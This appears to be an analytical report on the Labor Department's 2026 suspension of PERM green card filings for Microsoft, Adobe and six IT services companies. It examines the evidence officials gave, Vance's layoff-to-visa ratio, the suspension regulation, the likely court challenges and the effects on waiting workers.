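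### What officials had alleged when they stopped the filings

By October 8, the Labor Department had suspended nine companies, counting Cloudera. It had published a detailed accusation against only one of them.

| Company | Filings stopped | What officials had publicly alleged | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudera | May 12 | Seven jobs kept off the careers site, with an email address that rejected outside applicants | Evidence from the Justice Department | 180 days, with a possible extension |
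| Cognizant | September 8 | Nothing specific | An investigation with the White House task force | Not stated |
| Microsoft | October 8 | Abuse of the system, based on layoffs compared with visas and green cards | "Multiple active federal investigations" | "As long as it needs to" |
| Adobe | October 8 | Nothing specific | "Multiple active federal investigations" | "As long as it needs to" |
| Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL, Capgemini | October 8 | Nothing specific | "Ongoing criminal investigations" | "As long as it needs to" |

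Morrison Foerster said the October investigations concerned alleged fraud, willful misrepresentation and misuse of immigration programs, but that description includes no specific act by any company. When Vance accused Microsoft, he didn't describe a flawed advertisement or a rejected applicant either.

Officials may well know more than they have said, because investigators often withhold evidence until they bring charges. The Justice Department investigated Cloudera for more than fifteen months before it sued, and for most of that time an outsider would have seen nothing. But the Labor Department waited for that suit before it stopped Cloudera's filings. If it had acted on an investigation alone, as it did in October, it could have suspended Cloudera's filings in January 2025, when the government had only one person's complaint about a returned email.

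## Does the evidence show that the companies abused the system?

Officials have published no evidence that any of the eight companies committed fraud in the PERM program. On October 8 they mostly gave totals of layoffs, H-1B approvals and green cards. Those totals relate to a separate charge, that companies replaced Americans with foreign workers, which a company could do without breaking the law. Vance also complained about job advertisements that attract nobody. A company might have committed fraud, replaced Americans or run such advertisements without doing the other two.

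### Fraud in the applications

PERM fraud means an employer knowingly swore to something false. It might have claimed that no qualified American applied when one did, demanded experience that it doesn't ask of its other hires, or hidden a recent layoff. To prove fraud, an investigator would compare the form with the résumés, rejection reasons and layoff notices in the company's files, and then show that someone knew the form was wrong, because a careless recruiter can make the same false statement by mistake.

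No official has published such a comparison for any of the eight companies. The Cloudera complaint, which concerns a different company, comes closest. By mid-October nobody had charged any of the eight, according to IANS's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith hits back at Vance over H-1B, green-card curbs* (2026), and no charges appear to have become public since. IANS's *Microsoft defends H-1B hiring amid US action* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft's first statement did not address the legal grounds for its suspension, but officials had given the company no specific allegation to answer.

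An active investigation is some evidence of abuse, since it means that officials suspect something, but it doesn't show how good their reasons are. Inspector General D'Esposito's later comments don't show this either. In November, after an outage of Microsoft's email service, he joked on X that the company could process 6,000 H-1B applications but found an inbox "a tougher assignment", as Gooding reported in *Trump Admin Questions Microsoft's H-1B Applications After Outage* (2026). The number of H-1B applications has no bearing on whether Microsoft lied on a PERM form.

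### Advertisements that attract nobody

Vance complained that companies run ineffective advertisements and then use the lack of applicants to justify hiring foreigners for less money. The Justice Department has brought cases accusing Facebook, Apple, OpenAI, Instacart and Cloudera of making PERM jobs harder to find or apply for than their other openings, which makes his complaint believable as a general point. But none of these five companies is on Sonderling's list, and officials have not described any advertisement by a company that is.

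Testing the charge means comparing a company's PERM advertisement with its ordinary advertisement for the same kind of job, by where each ran, how people could apply and how many did. Outsiders could do part of this, because newspaper advertisements, state job boards and careers pages are public, but the number of applicants is in the company's files.

A lack of applicants wouldn't prove much by itself, since the regulation requires Sunday newspaper advertisements that few software engineers read. It would be stronger evidence of abuse if a company got hundreds of applications when it advertised an engineering job normally and none when it advertised the same job in a PERM search. An internal message explaining why the company kept the job off its website would be stronger still.

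### One and a half foreign workers for each layoff

The most specific accusation was about Microsoft. According to ABC News' *Vance suspends Microsoft from a green card program* (2026), Vance added the company's 6,300 H-1B visas to its nearly 3,000 green cards, compared the total with 6,000 laid-off American workers, and said that for each of them Microsoft "replaced that worker with one and a half foreign indentured servants". The ratio is (6,300 + 3,000) / 6,000, or about 1.55.

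The H-1B figure is right, but it includes approvals for existing employees. Two-thirds of Microsoft's 6,258 approvals in fiscal 2025 were for people who already worked there, according to a CNBC analysis of federal data described by Tilo (2026) in *Two-thirds of Microsoft's H-1B approvals went to existing staff*. An employer needs a new approval to extend a worker's status and often to change the worker's job or location, so the same engineer can be counted in several years. Microsoft puts the share for existing employees higher, at about 80 percent of the roughly 6,000 applications it filed in the last fiscal year.

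Here is what happens to Vance's ratio as the count gets closer to new hires, keeping his 6,000 layoffs:

| What the count includes | Number | Per laid-off worker |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B approvals plus green cards (Vance) | about 9,300 | 1.55 |
| H-1B approvals alone | about 6,300 | 1.05 |
| Approvals for people new to Microsoft, if one-third were new (CNBC) | about 2,100 | 0.35 |
| Approvals for people new to Microsoft, if 20 percent were new (Microsoft) | about 1,260 | 0.21 |

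The last row is valid only if Vance and Microsoft were talking about the same filings, and they probably weren't. Vance's number matches approvals for the federal fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In October 2026, Microsoft described applications in "the last fiscal year", which should mean a later period whether it meant the federal fiscal year or its own, which ends in June.

Microsoft and the government may also be using different definitions. A graduate who already works at Microsoft on a student visa and then moves to an H-1B is an existing employee to Microsoft, but the government would normally record that H-1B as new employment.

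Still, the company's share has been fairly steady. When Vance made a similar accusation in 2025, Microsoft answered that 78 percent of its petitions over the previous 12 months were extensions for existing employees, according to CFO Dive. Federal data from part of fiscal 2025 are consistent with that. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft applied to fill thousands of foreign worker positions*, published in the middle of that year, lists 2,862 approvals for Microsoft up to that point, of which 184 were for new hires and 399 for people transferring from other employers, or 20 percent combined. That count probably missed many new hires, because employers file most first-time H-1B petitions in the spring. The full-year figure of one-third may be better for Vance's period, which would make the ratio about 0.35.

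### Counting the same person twice

Adding green cards to H-1B approvals makes the ratio a worse measure of replacement, because the two groups overlap. Most people Microsoft sponsors for a green card probably already work there on an H-1B.

The immigration rules also link the two filings. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rolling Tech Layoffs Snag Green Card Prospects for H-1B Workers* (2023), a worker can extend an H-1B beyond the usual six years, for three years at a time once the government has approved the employer's immigrant petition, or for one year if a PERM application or petition has been pending for at least 365 days. An engineer in a seventh year at Microsoft might get a PERM certification in January and an H-1B extension in June. Vance's sum would count that engineer as two foreigners who replaced laid-off Americans, though the engineer joined years before the layoffs.

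If everyone in the green card figure also had an H-1B approval that year, the total would be 6,300 people at most, and the ratio would fall from 1.55 to 1.05 before any adjustment for renewals. The real overlap is probably smaller, because an H-1B approval can last three years and not everyone needs a new one in the year their green card paperwork is processed. Only records that track individual workers would show the actual overlap.

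The dates are a bigger problem for Vance's claim. He didn't explain what he meant by "almost 3,000 green cards", but the figure most likely refers to PERM certifications. In early 2026 the Labor Department was taking about 500 days to decide an application. If decisions took about that long in earlier years, Microsoft filed the applications for its 2025 certifications in 2023 or 2024, before it began its 2025 layoffs in May. If Vance meant finished green cards, the process started even earlier. Either way, Microsoft is very unlikely to have sponsored those workers to replace the people it laid off in 2025.

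### Which 6,000 layoffs?

Vance's figure of "6,000 American workers" laid off is also doubtful. Microsoft cut about 6,000 jobs in May 2025, a few hundred in June and about 9,000 more in July, according to the Washington Examiner, which found it unclear how many of those people were American. Gooding put the year's total at around 16,000 worldwide. Vance's figure may be the May round alone, which would mean it wrongly counts everyone in that round as American and leaves out more than half of the year's layoffs. It could also be someone's estimate of the number of Americans in the larger total.

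His ratio of visas and green cards to layoffs falls as a company lays off more people, making the company look better, which is a good reason not to use it. With the higher figure of 16,000 layoffs, his own count of 9,300 visas and green cards comes to 0.58 per layoff.

### What would count as replacement?

Correcting the ratio doesn't clear Microsoft. Tech Times UK's *Did Microsoft Replace Laid-Off Staff With Foreign Workers?* (2026) noted that Microsoft's figures don't prove whether any of these workers directly replaced a laid-off employee. Even 0.21 per layoff is more than 1,200 people. If Microsoft hired some of them to do the work of Americans it had just dismissed in the same city, those Americans would have a fair complaint.

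Vance could also make a better argument from the H-1B renewals. If a company has to cut engineers and renews one engineer's H-1B while laying off an American who does the same job, it has chosen between them, even though it hasn't hired a replacement. Microsoft says that H-1B workers also lost their jobs in the 2025 cuts. It hasn't published how many, so it is impossible to tell whether they were more or less likely than their American colleagues to be laid off.

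To settle this, investigators would need the occupation, location and citizenship status of each worker Microsoft dismissed and of everyone it kept or hired in comparable jobs. The Justice Department could get these records in a discrimination case. Dismissing people because they are American can violate section 1324b, the law the department used against Facebook.

Replacement without that motive is often legal. "It's explicitly legal to replace Americans with H-1B workers," John Miano of the Immigration Reform Law Institute, a critic of the program, told the Washington Examiner, blaming Congress. Employers with a high share of H-1B staff have extra duties to recruit and protect US workers, but MyVisaJobs' *Microsoft Corporation* lists Microsoft as outside that group. Vance could therefore be right that Microsoft prefers foreign workers to the people it laid off without having described PERM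 fraud.

Microsoft President Brad Smith gave the company's fullest reply in an interview with Politico in Dublin on October 14. He called the charge that Microsoft had replaced 6,000 people with 9,000 foreigners "completely off base" and suggested that someone had given Vance inaccurate information. He said the vast majority of the green card applications were for long-time employees, because the backlog is so long. He also said Microsoft had hired more than 9,000 US-born workers in the previous year, according to IANS. If that hiring figure covers roughly the same period as the H-1B figures, Microsoft hired between four and seven US-born workers for each new H-1B worker.

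Smith's point about long-time employees is a good answer to Vance but not to an accusation of PERM fraud. In the labor market test, an employer must check whether a qualified American is available for the job, however long the foreign worker has held it. If Microsoft ran a sham search to fill the job of an engineer it had employed for ten years, the application would still be fraudulent.

Microsoft's other defense is similarly limited. It said its remaining H-1B applications were for people already living legally in the United States and amounted to only 1 percent of its US workforce. But each of those people still took a job at Microsoft that an American might have wanted.

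The H-1B totals also don't explain why Vance considered Microsoft the worst offender. Amazon received 19,178 H-1B approvals in fiscal 2025, about three times as many as Microsoft, and hired almost four times as many H-1B workers from outside its own staff, according to Tilo. Meta also had slightly more approvals than Microsoft. Neither company is under suspension, but Adobe, which ranked only 45th among H-1B sponsors, is. If officials chose the companies because of what investigators found in their PERM files, that would explain the list, but the H-1B totals would then be irrelevant.

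### Microsoft's filings after the layoffs

International Business Times' *Microsoft's Green Card Filings Reveal A Striking Pattern After Mass Layoffs* (2026) describes a late-November analysis of Labor Department records by Adam Ali, co-founder of the data site PERM Tracker. Ali found that Microsoft filed just 23 green card (PERM) applications in the 11 months after its 2025 layoffs. Microsoft disclosed layoffs in 86 percent of its applications that the department decided in fiscal 2026, up from 79 percent the year before.

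A company that wanted to give its laid-off workers' jobs permanently to foreigners would likely have filed far more than 23 applications. Filings commonly drop like this after layoffs because of the six-month rule on considering laid-off workers, and each new round of layoffs restarts the six months. Google paused its new filings after its layoffs in January 2023, and immigration lawyers told Bloomberg Government at the time that other large technology companies would probably have to do the same.

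Microsoft's slowdown lasted longer than six months. The company may have needed more time to get new wage determinations and recruit, or it may have been expecting the further cuts it announced in July 2026. It may also have wanted to avoid unwanted attention. Kevin Lynn, who founded a group critical of temporary visas, said in 2023 that Google was pausing for that reason and would resume "when the layoff news cycle dies down". The records would not show whether a company paused out of caution about the rule or about publicity.

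The figure of 23 could be too low. The Labor Department lists applications in its quarterly case files only after deciding them, and many that Microsoft filed in early 2026 would still have been pending that autumn. If Ali relied on those files alone, he would have missed those pending applications.

The delay also helps explain how Microsoft can be the largest filer of PERM applications, as The Korea Times reported from Labor Department data, while filing almost none. Applications take well over a year to be decided, so a ranking based on decided applications mostly reflects what companies filed one or two years earlier. A ranking that covers several years would also put Microsoft high, because it would include those earlier filings. Microsoft could hardly have led in new applications during those 11 months if Ali's count is even roughly right.

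By late February 2026, MyVisaJobs listed 97 green card labor applications from Microsoft for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, which seems to conflict with his number. But these are probably applications that the department decided in that period, not ones that Microsoft filed then. The site also listed 347 requests for prevailing wages, the step before recruitment, which suggests that Microsoft expected to sponsor more people later.

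The 86 percent figure shows that Microsoft wasn't routinely hiding its layoffs from the department, which would be one type of fraud. An employer must disclose on the form whether it has recently laid off people from the same or a related occupation in the area, and Microsoft reported such layoffs in most of these applications. Most of the disclosures probably concern cuts before 2025, given how long the applications took.

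The percentage can't show whether Microsoft then contacted the people it had laid off and considered them fairly. Microsoft's files would include the notices and any replies. An auditor could have asked for these records before the department made its decisions, since the company had disclosed the layoffs on the form.

In October, Microsoft also offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees in four countries, as Blake reported in *Microsoft's 60,000 Worker Buyout Adds to H-1B Visa Uncertainty* (2026). The PERM rule defines a layoff as an involuntary separation, so people who choose a buyout wouldn't normally count as laid off. Microsoft could therefore shrink its US workforce considerably through buyouts without having to offer them a PERM job.

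### Three million workers since 2009

Sonderling said that since 2009 the eight companies had requested almost 3 million workers and received more than 230,000 H-1B approvals and more than 100,000 PERM certifications. According to Blake, he concluded that the companies had taken "hundreds of thousands of jobs" from Americans.

The 3 million can't plausibly be H-1B petitions. The government rejects very few of those. In fiscal 2025, it denied 105 of Microsoft's 6,363, or less than 2 percent, according to MyVisaJobs. Many workers also miss out in the annual lottery for new H-1Bs, but hardly enough to explain a gap of nearly 2.8 million.

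"Requested" almost certainly means positions listed on labor condition applications, and a company does not have to fill those positions. According to MyVisaJobs, a company may also need a new application when an H-1B worker renews or moves to another location. IT services companies move engineers between clients, so one person could account for many "requests" over the years.

The two counts differed widely at Microsoft. In roughly the first half of fiscal 2025, the company listed 14,181 positions, including about 9,700 for new hires, according to the Washington Examiner. In the full year, it received only about 2,100 H-1B approvals for people new to the company, according to CNBC's analysis. Microsoft told the Examiner that the number of positions far exceeded the number of petitions it had filed.

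The figure of three million is also plausible. WBAP's *New DOL Data* (2026) reported 830,710 certified H-1B positions in the Labor Department's third-quarter data for fiscal 2026. Three million over about 17 years averages roughly 176,000 a year, a believable share for eight companies that all rank among the top 50 H-1B sponsors.

The total of 230,000 approvals seems low. It averages about 13,500 a year for all eight companies, yet Microsoft alone had 6,258 in fiscal 2025 and Cognizant had 9,413 in 2020. Sonderling may have counted only first-time approvals and left out the renewals that Vance included when he accused Microsoft at the same event.

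His "hundreds of thousands of jobs" also has the double-counting problem, because many of the 100,000 people with certifications are probably among the 230,000 with H-1B approvals. Even without double-counting, the total would equal the number of jobs taken from Americans only if every one of these workers had kept an American out of work. Establishing that would require research on hiring.

### How the other companies replied

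The other seven companies have said little. On the day of the order, The Korea Times reported that Tata Consultancy Services declined to comment and that the other six did not immediately respond. By the next day, Tata had said that the restrictions would not affect its workforce strategy and that it planned to hire 15,000 people, according to a headline on INDIA New England News' *Microsoft Defends H-1B Hiring Practices Amid US Green Card Restrictions* (2026). That statement addresses investors' worries more than an accusation of fraud.

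Nasscom, the Indian IT industry's trade body, said that Indian technology companies had significantly reduced their reliance on the H-1B and that relatively few of their US workers sought green cards through PERM. Sonderling's totals give some support to the claim about PERM. The eight companies received 100,000 certifications, an average of about 6,000 a year, and Microsoft alone may have received nearly 3,000 in one year. If that year was typical, the other seven averaged only about 430 each a year. Despite the reported reduction in H-1B reliance, Tata and Infosys were still the second- and third-largest employers of approved H-1B workers in fiscal 2026.

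Nasscom's reply suggests that these companies have less to lose from the suspension than Microsoft does. It doesn't address whether they were honest in the applications they did file.

### Are the foreign workers cheaper?

Vance said the workers Microsoft brought in "are earning wages that are far below the average for American citizens". Microsoft replied that it pays H-1B employees the same as anyone else doing comparable work and that its wages are among the highest in all H-1B filings, according to ABC News. Smith said the same compensation system applies to everyone at the company.

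Vance was presumably comparing the pay of sponsored workers with that of Americans in similar jobs. The median salary for Microsoft's sponsored positions is $152,620, according to Ellis' *Microsoft H-1B Sponsorship*, which a company that sells immigration services compiled from Labor Department filings. That is far above what most Americans earn, so his claim is hard to believe if he meant Americans in general. But a company-wide median is little use for comparing similar jobs, since it doesn't include what Microsoft pays its American engineers at the same level in the same place.

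In criticizing the H-1B, the Washington Examiner cited a lower figure from a government report, a median salary of $94,000 for new H-1B holders, which it considered too low for world-class skills. It also quoted Ron Hira and Bharath Gopalaswamy, who wrote in a 2019 Atlantic Council report that most H-1B workers have "no more than ordinary skills". That is a serious objection to Vance's description of the whole program as one for the best of the best. But the $94,000 median covers new H-1B holders at every kind of employer, many of them early in their careers, so it is weak evidence about pay at Microsoft.

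It might be more relevant to the six services companies. Ira Mehlman of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns for less immigration, told the newspaper that labor contractors take a cut of their workers' wages. He gave no figures for any of the companies on Sonderling's list, and officials haven't published any.

Microsoft's promise of equal pay for "comparable work" depends on who decides which work is comparable. A company could pay everyone at a given level the same and still place its foreign engineers a level too low. The government could check for this by comparing pay, including bonuses and stock, for people with the same duties, experience and location. It has good reason to do so, because the law requires an H-1B employer to pay those workers at least what it pays its other workers in similar jobs. If Microsoft has been underpaying its H-1B workers, it has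 broken that rule regardless of what happened in its PERM searches.

Vance's phrase "indentured servants" is an exaggeration, since H-1B workers can resign or move to another employer that files for them. But it has some basis, because changing jobs is difficult for them, and even a promotion within the same company can be, as Bloomberg Government reported. Mehlman argued that this gives employers more control over these workers' wages than over Americans' wages. An approved immigrant petition makes workers less dependent on their employer and a green card ends that dependence, so blocking PERM applications keeps them in the position Vance complained about.

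## Does the law allow such a suspension?

A Labor Department regulation lets officials freeze a company's PERM applications while investigators look into possible fraud in the program. If the investigations that Sonderling mentioned are about PERM, the freeze on the eight companies' pending applications is probably lawful. The regulation gives much weaker support for refusing new applications, and none for barring a company from the program until it hires more Americans.

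The department does not appear to have cited this regulation, or any other legal authority, for the October order, but the regulation is the most likely basis. When the department suspended Cloudera in May, it referred to its "existing suspension authority" in a passage that closely follows the regulation's wording. According to Morrison Foerster, the October investigations also cover misuse of immigration programs, which the regulation does not list as a ground for suspension.

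### How a suspension works

The regulation is section 656.31 of title 20 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and FindLaw has the full text. A suspension goes through these steps:

1. The department learns that an employer may have committed fraud or willful misrepresentation in the PERM program, or that another government body is investigating the employer for it.
2. If the department learned of the possible fraud itself, it must refer the matter to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security or another suitable body, with a copy to the Inspector General.
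3. The department may then suspend processing of any PERM application that involves the employer. It must tell the employer in writing, unless the investigators ask it in writing not to.
4. The suspension can last up to 180 days at first. By then, if investigators have brought no criminal charges or a court case is still going, the National Certifying Officer may restart some or all of the applications. The officer may instead extend the suspension until the investigations and court cases end.
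5. Once a court or agency has decided whether there was fraud, the department decides each pending application on its merits.

Officials need only learn of "possible" fraud, but the suspected act has to be deliberate. Most of the current wording comes from the Department of Labor's *Labor Certification for the Permanent Employment of Aliens in the United States* (2007), whose preamble defines a willful misrepresentation as one made intentionally and knowingly. Suspecting a company of careless paperwork would therefore not be enough.

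The first 180 days, counted from October 8, 2026, end on April 6, 2027. Cognizant's should end on March 7 if its suspension began on the day the Inspector General announced it. Under the regulation, the period runs from the day a suspension began, so naming Cognizant again in October shouldn't have given Sonderling an extra month.

The text does not require the officer to find new evidence before extending a suspension, or to explain why an investigation is taking so long. The April date is therefore a deadline for deciding whether to extend the suspension, and the eight companies can't count on resuming green card filings then.

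### Denial and debarment

The same section also lets the department deny an employer's application or debar the employer, which means formally excluding it from the program.

| | Denial | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it affects | One application | Any application involving the employer | The employer's access to PERM |
| Grounds | A finding of false statements, fraud or another violation | Possible fraud, or an investigation into it | A finding of serious misconduct, such as willful false statements or a pattern of violations |
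| Length | Final, though the employer can file again | 180 days, then until investigations and court cases end | Up to three years |
| Appeal inside the department | Yes | None in the regulation | Yes, and an appeal puts the debarment on hold |

Appeals go to the Board of Alien Labor Certification Appeals, a panel of the department's administrative judges, but a suspended company has no decision to appeal. In 2013 Microsoft had a group of PERM cases before the board about the duty to notify laid-off workers, and the Chamber of Commerce and the American Immigration Council filed briefs, according to the law firm Mintz's *Holding the DOL Accountable in PERM Labor Certification Adjudications* (2013).

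An employer facing debarment has substantial protections. The department must explain in detail what the employer did wrong, and the board can hold a hearing at which the employer questions witnesses. The department must also start debarment proceedings within six years after the application at issue was filed or, if there is a pattern, after the last application in it was filed. Sonderling's totals go back to 2009, so many of the applications in them are too old to support a debarment by themselves.

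A company that the department has found guilty of fraud learns the reasons, can appeal before the penalty starts, and is barred for three years at most. Oddly, a company that is only under suspicion might therefore be treated worse, since it might learn almost nothing and stay suspended for longer if the investigation is slow enough.

### What the power was for

Since 1977, the department has been able to suspend applications over possible fraud. In 2007 it extended the initial suspension period from 90 days to 180.

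Officials had in mind fraud involving the sale of certifications. These could be sold because an employer could then swap one foreign worker for another on an application or an approved certification. The Department of Labor described one attorney who filed about 2,700 fraudulent applications for fees of up to $20,000 each. In many such cases the job was fictitious, while in others the employer steered a real job to a particular foreigner in return for a kickback.

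A suspension makes sense against a scheme like this, because the department could otherwise certify hundreds of jobs that didn't exist while investigators worked. The department justified the longer period by citing this history of fraud and its duty to cooperate with criminal investigators. Neither reason concerns how many Americans a company employs.

Nearly everyone who commented on the proposed suspension rules objected. One commenter read the proposal as allowing indefinite suspensions and preferred denials or supervised recruitment. The department kept the provision, saying the history of fraud outweighed the objections.

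The department was more cautious about debarment, which it called "an extraordinary remedy" for the most serious circumstances. When a commenter suggested permanently banning repeat offenders, the department replied that it wanted more experience first and should ask for public comment before allowing such bans. If officials now sought to ban a company permanently, its lawyers could cite that reply.

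### Did officials have grounds in October?

The department can start a suspension only if it has learned of possible PERM fraud, which it must then refer to investigators, or if someone is already investigating. Vance's public accusation, which compared Microsoft's layoffs with its visas, meets neither condition because he did not point to a suspected lie on a PERM form.

Sonderling, however, said that investigations of all eight companies were under way. For the six services companies, he pointed to criminal investigations led by D'Esposito. Those companies' lawyers probably wouldn't succeed in arguing that an Inspector General inside the Labor Department isn't another "government entity", even though the regulation mentions the Inspector General separately, as a recipient of copies of referrals. The Inspector General's office is a government body, and even if it doesn't count, the department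 could have learned of possible fraud from the office's suspicions. In that case, the department would need to show that it had made a referral.

Microsoft and Adobe have a better argument, because Sonderling did not say what the federal investigations of them were about. The regulation requires possible fraud "in connection with the permanent labor certification program". An investigation into H-1B petitions alone wouldn't qualify, and neither would a discrimination case unless the investigators also suspected that the company had misled the Labor Department. The Justice Department accused Cloudera of both, saying it had discouraged American applicants and then certified that it had searched in good faith.

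It is also unclear whether the department sent the eight companies the written notice that the regulation requires. The department explained in 2007 that this requirement has an exception because a warning can damage an investigation. That reason is weak for a company that the Labor Secretary has already named at a press conference.

### Refusing new applications

The regulation lets the department "suspend processing" of applications. Sonderling went further when he said that the department would not accept new ones.

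The difference matters for priority dates, which set workers' places in the green card queue. Workers would still get a place if the department accepted new applications and left them unread, but they get none if their employers can't file.

The rest of the section suggests that it was meant for applications the department already had. After an acquittal, for example, the Certifying Officer must decide "each pending permanent labor certification application". An application that the department refused to accept is not pending, so nobody would decide it. The department created debarment to keep employers out of the program. The Cloudera announcement also covered applications filed by or for the company and did not mention refusing new ones.

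The companies' reading fits the section better, but the government's is possible. Its lawyers could argue that accepting an application is the first step in processing it, so the power to stop processing includes the power to stop accepting applications. They could add that the regulation covers "any" application involving the employer, with no exception for later ones.

### Waiting until a company hires Americans

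Vance tied Microsoft's return to its hiring of Americans, which the regulation doesn't mention.

Under the regulation, a suspension depends on investigations and court cases, not on how many Americans a company hires. A company could double its American hiring and remain under investigation. If investigators cleared a company that had hired no Americans in the meantime, the department would have no basis for continuing to hold its applications. A finding of fraud also ends the suspension, and the department must then decide the applications one by one. It can deny them or begin debarment.

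Officials could get much of what Vance wants without breaking the rule. They can extend a suspension for as long as an investigation stays open and offer a settlement in the meantime. Cloudera's settlement included a commitment to take in five service members a year. If Microsoft agreed to hire more Americans in return for a quick end to its case, it would be hard to show that officials had gone beyond what the regulation allows.

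### The government's case

The government's best argument is that nobody has a right to a PERM certification. The employer has the burden of proof, so an official with reason to doubt an employer's word could reasonably wait.

The department also relies heavily on employers' word, because they run the labor market test themselves. If investigators find signs that a company has been lying about its searches, the department would be foolish to keep approving the company's applications while it waits for an indictment.

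Government lawyers could look beyond the regulation to *Janik Paving & Construction v. Brock*, a 1987 appeals court decision that the Department of Labor relied on in 2007. The court let the department debar a contractor under an overtime law that provided for civil and criminal penalties but did not mention debarment. It reasoned that debarment may be necessary to enforce a law effectively. If the department has inherent power to protect its programs, it might not need the regulation to refuse new applications.

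*Janik* supports the department's case less than it first seems to. By the department's own summary, the power applies to an employer that "has acted contrary to the welfare of U.S. workers", and nobody has yet shown that any of the eight companies did. Courts also generally hold an agency to its own regulations. The department has written rules on when it can suspend or debar an employer, so it would struggle to claim a broader, unwritten power to do the same thing.

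### The companies' case

The companies would rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. It requires courts to set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. An agency must normally follow its own rules, give reasons for its actions, and explain why it treats similar cases differently.

Officials have given the companies several possible arguments against the suspension. They have published no findings and have not explained why Adobe is on the list when much larger sponsors are not. They have also combined a lawful reason, the investigations, with one that the regulation doesn't recognize. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the department's stated reason contrived. Microsoft could argue that the fraud investigations are likewise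 a cover for pressure over hiring, and quote Vance as evidence.

However, a judge who saw real evidence of PERM fraud in the department's files would probably uphold the freeze on pending applications, whatever Vance had said about hiring.

The department has lost cases before over how it made rules for this program. In *Medellin v. Bustos* (1988), an appeals court ruled against it for revoking a certification under an internal staff guide that had never been opened to public comment and that contradicted the department's own regulation. In *Kooritzky v. Reich* (1994), another appeals court threw out the department's first ban on swapping workers because of how it had made the rule. A refusal to accept new applications, announced at a press conference, could face the same objection as the staff guide, that the public had no chance to comment.

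The companies could go further and argue that the department never had the power to debar employers from PERM. Congress wrote debarment into the laws on several temporary visas, including the H-1B, but not into the law on PERM. In 2007 the department answered that Congress had assumed the department already had this power. It also cited a 1990 law that lets the public send it evidence about PERM applications, and inferred that Congress meant the department to act on that evidence. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency, so the department would need to persuade the court that its reading is correct. A judge who could rule for the companies on narrower grounds would probably avoid the question.

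### The ruling on 75 countries

The companies' most useful recent precedent is *Catholic Legal Immigration Network v. Rubio*. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to citizens of 75 countries while it reconsidered how officers judge whether an applicant will depend on public assistance. It chose countries whose immigrants received such assistance in more than 30 percent of their households in the United States. On August 21, Judge Jeannette Vargas of the federal court in Manhattan called the policy "patently unlawful", according to the human resources association SHRM.

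The visa policy worked much like the PERM freeze. People could still apply and attend interviews, but officers were told not to finish their cases, and the policy had no end date. Vargas held that the law requires officers to assess each applicant individually, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had exceeded his authority by having officers turn people away solely because of their nationality.

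Workers could make a similar argument against the Labor Department, partly because of what it wrote in 2007. The department defended its ban on swapping one worker for another by arguing that immigration law "treats each alien individually" and that each certification concerns one specific person. An engineer at Adobe could fairly ask why the department won't look at their application.

But the Labor Department has a stronger case than the State Department did, because a regulation expressly lets it halt every application from an employer under investigation, and it says it chose the companies for their own suspected conduct. The ruling would therefore be more useful against the refusal of new applications and the hiring condition, which the regulation doesn't clearly cover. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, since it comes from a single trial judge.

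### Could the companies get into court?

No lawsuit over the October order had come to light by early December 2026.

The companies would have the simplest claim, since the department is holding or refusing their applications. A trade association could sue for its members. Workers have an interest too, but the PERM application belongs to the employer, and the government would probably argue that the law doesn't let an employee challenge its handling. In a similar situation, some courts have let workers contest decisions on the immigrant petitions that employers filed for them after the PERM stage.

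The government would also argue that any suit is too early. Courts generally review only an agency's final action, meaning a decision that completes its deliberations and has legal consequences. The department could describe a suspension as a pause before the real decision. This is a serious obstacle for a suit over pending applications. An ordinary review already takes about ten months, so a company would struggle to show after two months that the freeze had delayed it unreasonably. The claim would get stronger after April 6 if the department extended the suspension without giving a reason.

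The refusal of new applications looks more final. The department has nothing left to decide about an application it won't accept, and the worker loses time in the queue every day. Vargas' ruling also shows that a court can strike down an open-ended pause without waiting for the agency to end it.

If the companies won in court, little might change at first. According to the Department of Labor, a federal judge in California ruled on August 26, 2026, that the department's method for setting farmworkers' minimum pay under the H-2A visa was unlawful, but left the existing rates in place until the department produced new ones. A judge in a PERM case could similarly tell the department to explain its decision and leave the suspension in force in the meantime. If the department had evidence of fraud, it could then issue a properly documented suspension.

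This may be one reason the companies have held back. A company under criminal investigation also has little to gain from publicly fighting the officials who will decide whether to charge it, particularly if it hopes to settle.

### The Fragomen audits

Outside pressure has made the department change course before. On June 2, 2008, it announced in a press release that it would audit all corporate clients of the immigration law firm Fragomen. According to Mondaq's *US Labor Department Targets Employers and Lawyers for Perceived Immigration Fraud*, the department objected to what some of the firm's lawyers had reportedly told clients during PERM recruitment. The department held that an employer that didn't normally use immigration lawyers in hiring had no legitimate reason to consult them before hiring seemingly qualified US applicants.

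Immigration lawyers protested that this would stop them from advising their clients. Within days the department issued a "clarification" accepting that lawyers have a legitimate role in PERM recruitment. It later retreated again, according to the blog Nation of Immigrators, whose author was a critic of the department.

The department audited a whole group of employers because they shared a law firm. Similarly, an employer today could have its applications frozen because its lawyer is under investigation. But an audit is milder than a suspension, since an audited employer can send in its papers and get a decision. The department also put its legal position in writing in 2008, so lawyers could show where it was wrong. It has not published its legal position on the suspension of the eight companies.

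## What happens to the workers waiting for green cards?

The order most harms employees whose employer had not yet filed a PERM application for them. They can't get a place in the green card queue, and some will reach the six-year limit on their H-1B before the employer can file. Employees with an approved immigrant petition can mostly carry on as before.

| Worker's position on October 8, 2026 | Effect of the order | What could still go wrong |
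|---|---|---|
| No PERM application | The company cannot file one, so the worker gets no priority date | The H-1B may run out first |
| PERM application pending | The department stops work on it, but the filing date stands | A denial or withdrawal would lose the date |
| Certification granted, no petition filed | None | The certification expires after 180 days |
| Petition approved | None | A finding of fraud in the PERM application could undo the approval |
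| Green card application pending | None | The same, and work permits now expire sooner |

### What each group faces

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, once held an H-1B visa. McGowan pointed out in *Satya Nadella went from H-1B worker to Microsoft CEO* (2026) that the order stops Microsoft from helping its foreign employees take the same path.

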